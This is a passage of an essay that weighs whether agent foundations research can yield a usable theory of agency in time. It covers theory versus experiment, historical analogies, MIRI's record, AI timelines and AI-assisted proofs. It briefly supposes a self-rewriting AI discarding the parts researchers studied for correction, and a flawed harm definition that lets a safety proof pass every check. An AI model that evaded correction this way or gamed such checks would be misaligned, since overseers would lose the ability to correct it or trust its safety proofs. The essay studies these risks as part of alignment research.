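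Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at MIRI, accepts the comparison with biology but draws the opposite conclusion. After Linnaeus classified living things in the 18th century, a biologist could have said that the subject now had its concepts, even though Darwin's theory and genetics were still to come. Knowing a lot about a subject is therefore weak evidence that no major idea is missing. He also doubts that researchers can study trust or correction separately. A mind that can rewrite itself might discard the part they studied, so they would first have to know which parts last.

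Wyeth replies, much as Wentworth did about infinite loops, that people don't need to understand every possible mind if they can design one they know how to check. This favours Wyeth's narrower programme, but again it is less reassuring for a trained neural network.

*Agency is not a natural kind* suggests a way to avoid part of the dispute by comparing agency to the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, on which "the same person" is a convenient summary of other facts and can break down in strange cases. If agency is like this, developers need to know how a system makes decisions and acts on them, but they don't need to settle whether it is an agent. Whether the mouse on the ice counted as an agent depended on how researchers drew the model. This is some evidence for the view, but the test could also just be an early attempt to define a single concept of agency.

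### Theory without experiments

People also disagree about how anyone would find out that a theory of agency was wrong. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) says the field studies something in the real world by almost entirely mathematical methods, so he considers it neither mathematics nor science. He compares it to the theory of computation, where a person needs some experience of computing to form the concept but can then work out a great deal without experiments. He found it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his own work.

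An anonymous commenter replied that someone who works like this has no way to discover that the theory is irrelevant. The commenter thinks a theory of agency should already apply to people and current AI models, both of which researchers can study. If it explains nothing about either, there is little reason to trust it on a superintelligence. We also remember the pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't.

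A commenter called aysja answered with a list of ideas that began in thought, including information theory, Turing machines and Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity. The commenter added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. The critic replied that those theories succeeded because scientists went on to test them and discarded other theories that failed.

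Altair then clarified and moderated his position. He does worry constantly about whether his assumptions match reality, and he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. But after more than three years, he didn't yet have a theory to test.

Researchers can find some mistakes by reasoning alone, as they did with AIXI and utility indifference. But those were mathematical faults, or definitions that clearly missed what people wanted. A theory can avoid both and still describe nothing that anyone will build. Researchers could discover this only by comparing the theory with real systems, and the longer they put that off, the more work they risk wasting.

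Such comparisons are possible even for very idealised theories. In the same discussion, Wyeth reports having predicted that language models, without extra training, would be fairly good at predicting data from AIXI's weighted mixture of environments. The prediction could have failed, but apparently it was correct. Wyeth calls the connection "very loose", and success at this task doesn't show that the models are agents.

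### A dilemma about evidence

*Bunk in AF* (2026), by the pseudonymous Fernand0, argues that only two positions on agent foundations make sense, and rejects the compromise of continuing the field but with more evidence. Either agency has a self-contained theory, made of concepts and proofs, which needs no experiments, or it doesn't, in which case the field doesn't really exist and people should do empirical work on something else. On this view, building computers used the theory of computation but added nothing to it.

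The dilemma treats a finished theory and the search for one as the same thing. Euclid's geometry is built from proofs, so no measurement could refute a theorem in it. But measurement can test whether physical space fits Euclid's axioms, and Einstein concluded that it doesn't quite. Similarly, a theorem about agents could be beyond doubt even if its definition of an agent described no actual AI system. Researchers who want to use the theory for alignment need evidence about whether the definition fits real systems while they are still choosing between definitions.

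Even the theory of computation depends on the world more than the dilemma allows. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* distinguishes four levels at which people define computation: what an idealised machine can compute, how many steps a problem takes, what is practical in our universe, and what a particular chip does. Mathematicians can prove theorems about the idealised machine without observing the world. But there is also a rule of thumb that a problem is practical if the number of steps grows no faster than some power of its size, and this rule depends partly on facts about our universe. A theory of agency for use in alignment would probably have to cover several such levels, including claims about what training tends to produce.

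Fernand0 could reply that the empirical part isn't agent foundations, but somebody would still have to do that work, whatever it is called. It would help if they talked to the people writing the definitions.

### Computers, steam engines and rockets

Supporters of theory-first research often appeal to history. Altair's example is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair wrote that Turing did this to build better computers, but two commenters disputed that. Turing was trying to find out whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement is provable, which is a problem in pure mathematics.

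Turing's example shows that people can find the right concept by thought alone. He had good reason to believe he had found it, because he proved that his definition of computation covered exactly the same functions as Alonzo Church's completely different one. Nobody has proved anything similar for the main definitions of an agent. But the example doesn't show that theory has to come first, since Konrad Zuse finished a working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, apparently without knowing about Turing's paper.

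Quantum computing is a better example of theory leading practice, because researchers had algorithms for quantum computers long before they had useful machines. But they derived those algorithms from quantum mechanics, which physicists had tested for decades. Agent foundations has no equally well-tested theory to start from.

With steam engines, practice came first. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and James Watt greatly improved the design in the 1760s. Sadi Carnot didn't publish the beginnings of thermodynamics until 1824. In its modern form, his result is that no heat engine can turn more than a fraction

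1 − T_cold / T_hot

of its heat into work, where both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100°C and surroundings at 20°C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. This is the kind of result Wentworth wants, since it covers every possible engine. But engineers had managed without it for more than a century. They had also learned about safety from boilers that exploded, often killing people nearby. Steam engines therefore show that theory can come later when people survive the failures and learn from them, which is what premise 4 denies for a superintelligence.

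Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a parable published by MIRI, describes a world in which people are building ever more powerful rockets but nobody knows how to aim one at the Moon. A small institute is studying a simpler question, how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever. Critics complain that nobody plans to travel by cannonball. But readers know that this is the right question, because Newton asked it. If we ignore the air, a cannonball fired horizontally from near the ground will orbit at a speed of

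v = √(gR),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the Earth's radius. This comes to about 7.9 kilometres per second.

The parable is a good answer to people who dismiss idealised problems just because they are idealised. It can't show that agent foundations has found the right ones, because its persuasiveness depends on a theory we already know is correct. A similar story about medieval astrologers would make the same kind of work look foolish. Spaceflight also took a lot of trial and error after the theory existed. NASA's first six Ranger spacecraft, launched between 1961 and 1964 as part of a programme to photograph the Moon up close, all failed, more than 270 years after Newton published his laws.

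Nuclear weapons are closer to the situation in premise 4. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists had to consider whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't find out by trying, so they relied on theory and correctly calculated that it wouldn't. But they could base the calculation on years of laboratory measurements, and similar calculations sometimes failed. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb released about 15 megatons of energy instead of the expected 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. A theory of agency could also fail because of a wrong assumption.

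### The record so far

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, asked its technical advisers and outside academics to review MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its research agenda, which had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, partly because it was unsure of its own judgement. A year later it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher had reviewed the paper on logical induction very positively.

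These judgements are compatible, because progress in mathematics is uneven and the paper on logical induction came out after the first review. But one enthusiastic reviewer is weak evidence that the research would help to align a real system. In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, wrote that he found it hard to see how engineers would apply the theory to the systems they were likely to build. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason as thoughtful people do. He also noted that few AI researchers outside MIRI had been persuaded. He still thought the work deserved some support, because it might matter and hardly anyone else was doing it.

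MIRI itself became less hopeful. In 2020 it said that a separate, mostly unpublished research effort begun a few years earlier had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left later that year. MIRI accepted the warning in premises 1 to 4 and didn't conclude that the theory was impossible or useless, but it stopped expecting the theory to arrive on the schedule in premise 5. It therefore now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

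Independent researchers, academics and small groups continue the work on a small scale. LessWrong's *Agent foundations* page lists a paper on sequence prediction that Vanessa Kosoy announced in April 2026. Demski is still comparing ways around Löb's theorem, and Wentworth and Lorell are working on natural latents. Altair says the field isn't yet cohesive and that much of its work is hard for outsiders to understand. As with corrigibility, a lack of effort may explain some of the slow progress, but many capable people have looked at the problems and chosen to work on something else.

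### How long the theory has

Nearly 12 years after MIRI published its agenda, researchers have proved some notable theorems but have no accepted definition of "goal" that developers could use to check a trained network.

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive differ widely. In July 2026 the typical forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave a median of 2050, using a more demanding definition and assuming that such AI arrives this century. The institute says recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These forecasts don't cover superintelligence, which could come soon after general AI or much later.

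Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 5% chance each year of completing a usable theory. They would then have about a 10% chance of finishing by August 2028, 26% by October 2032 and 71% by 2050. So someone can believe that the theory exists and that people are working on it sensibly, but still think premise 5 is probably false because AI will arrive too soon. At the same rate, a long pause in AI development would make the theory much more likely to be finished in time.

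### What AI mathematics could speed up

AI systems might also speed up the theorists' work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Lorell's proof about natural latents shows that language models can already help write such proofs for agent foundations.

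How much time AI saves depends on how much of the work is proving theorems. Suppose a theory would take ten years without AI, and AI makes the proofs 100 times faster but doesn't help with anything else. If proofs would have taken nine of the ten years, the project now takes a little over one. If they would have taken only two, it still takes more than eight. Altair's account of his own work suggests that the second case is more realistic, at least for now. He says that researchers throw away many theorems but even more work from before the theorem stage, when they are still looking for the right objects to prove things about.

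A computer check also can't show that a definition means what people wanted. In Lean's main mathematical library, for instance, any number divided by zero is defined as zero. Suppose a researcher defined the harm an AI does as the total damage divided by the number of people affected. If the definition counted nobody as affected, perhaps because the damage fell on people not yet born, the harm would be zero and a proof of safety could pass every check. A theorem about corrigible agents could also be true only because no agent satisfies all its assumptions.

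Proofs that are easy to produce could still help indirectly with definitions. Wentworth's test for a true name is whether a definition implies other things that people expect of the concept, and AI could derive those implications in hours. It could also look for counterexamples, and might have found the flaws in many definitions of corrigibility in days instead of years. Researchers could then reject bad definitions much faster, though someone would still have to come up with a good one.

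AI systems may also come up with good formal concepts of agency. But people would have to judge whether a proposed definition of, say, manipulation captured what they cared about, and a definition with a subtle gap might look just as convincing as a correct one. They could reduce this danger by asking several independent systems to look for flaws in each definition, and by testing it on current models before relying on it. They would also have to hurry, because AI able to invent the theory could probably speed up the development of more capable AI.
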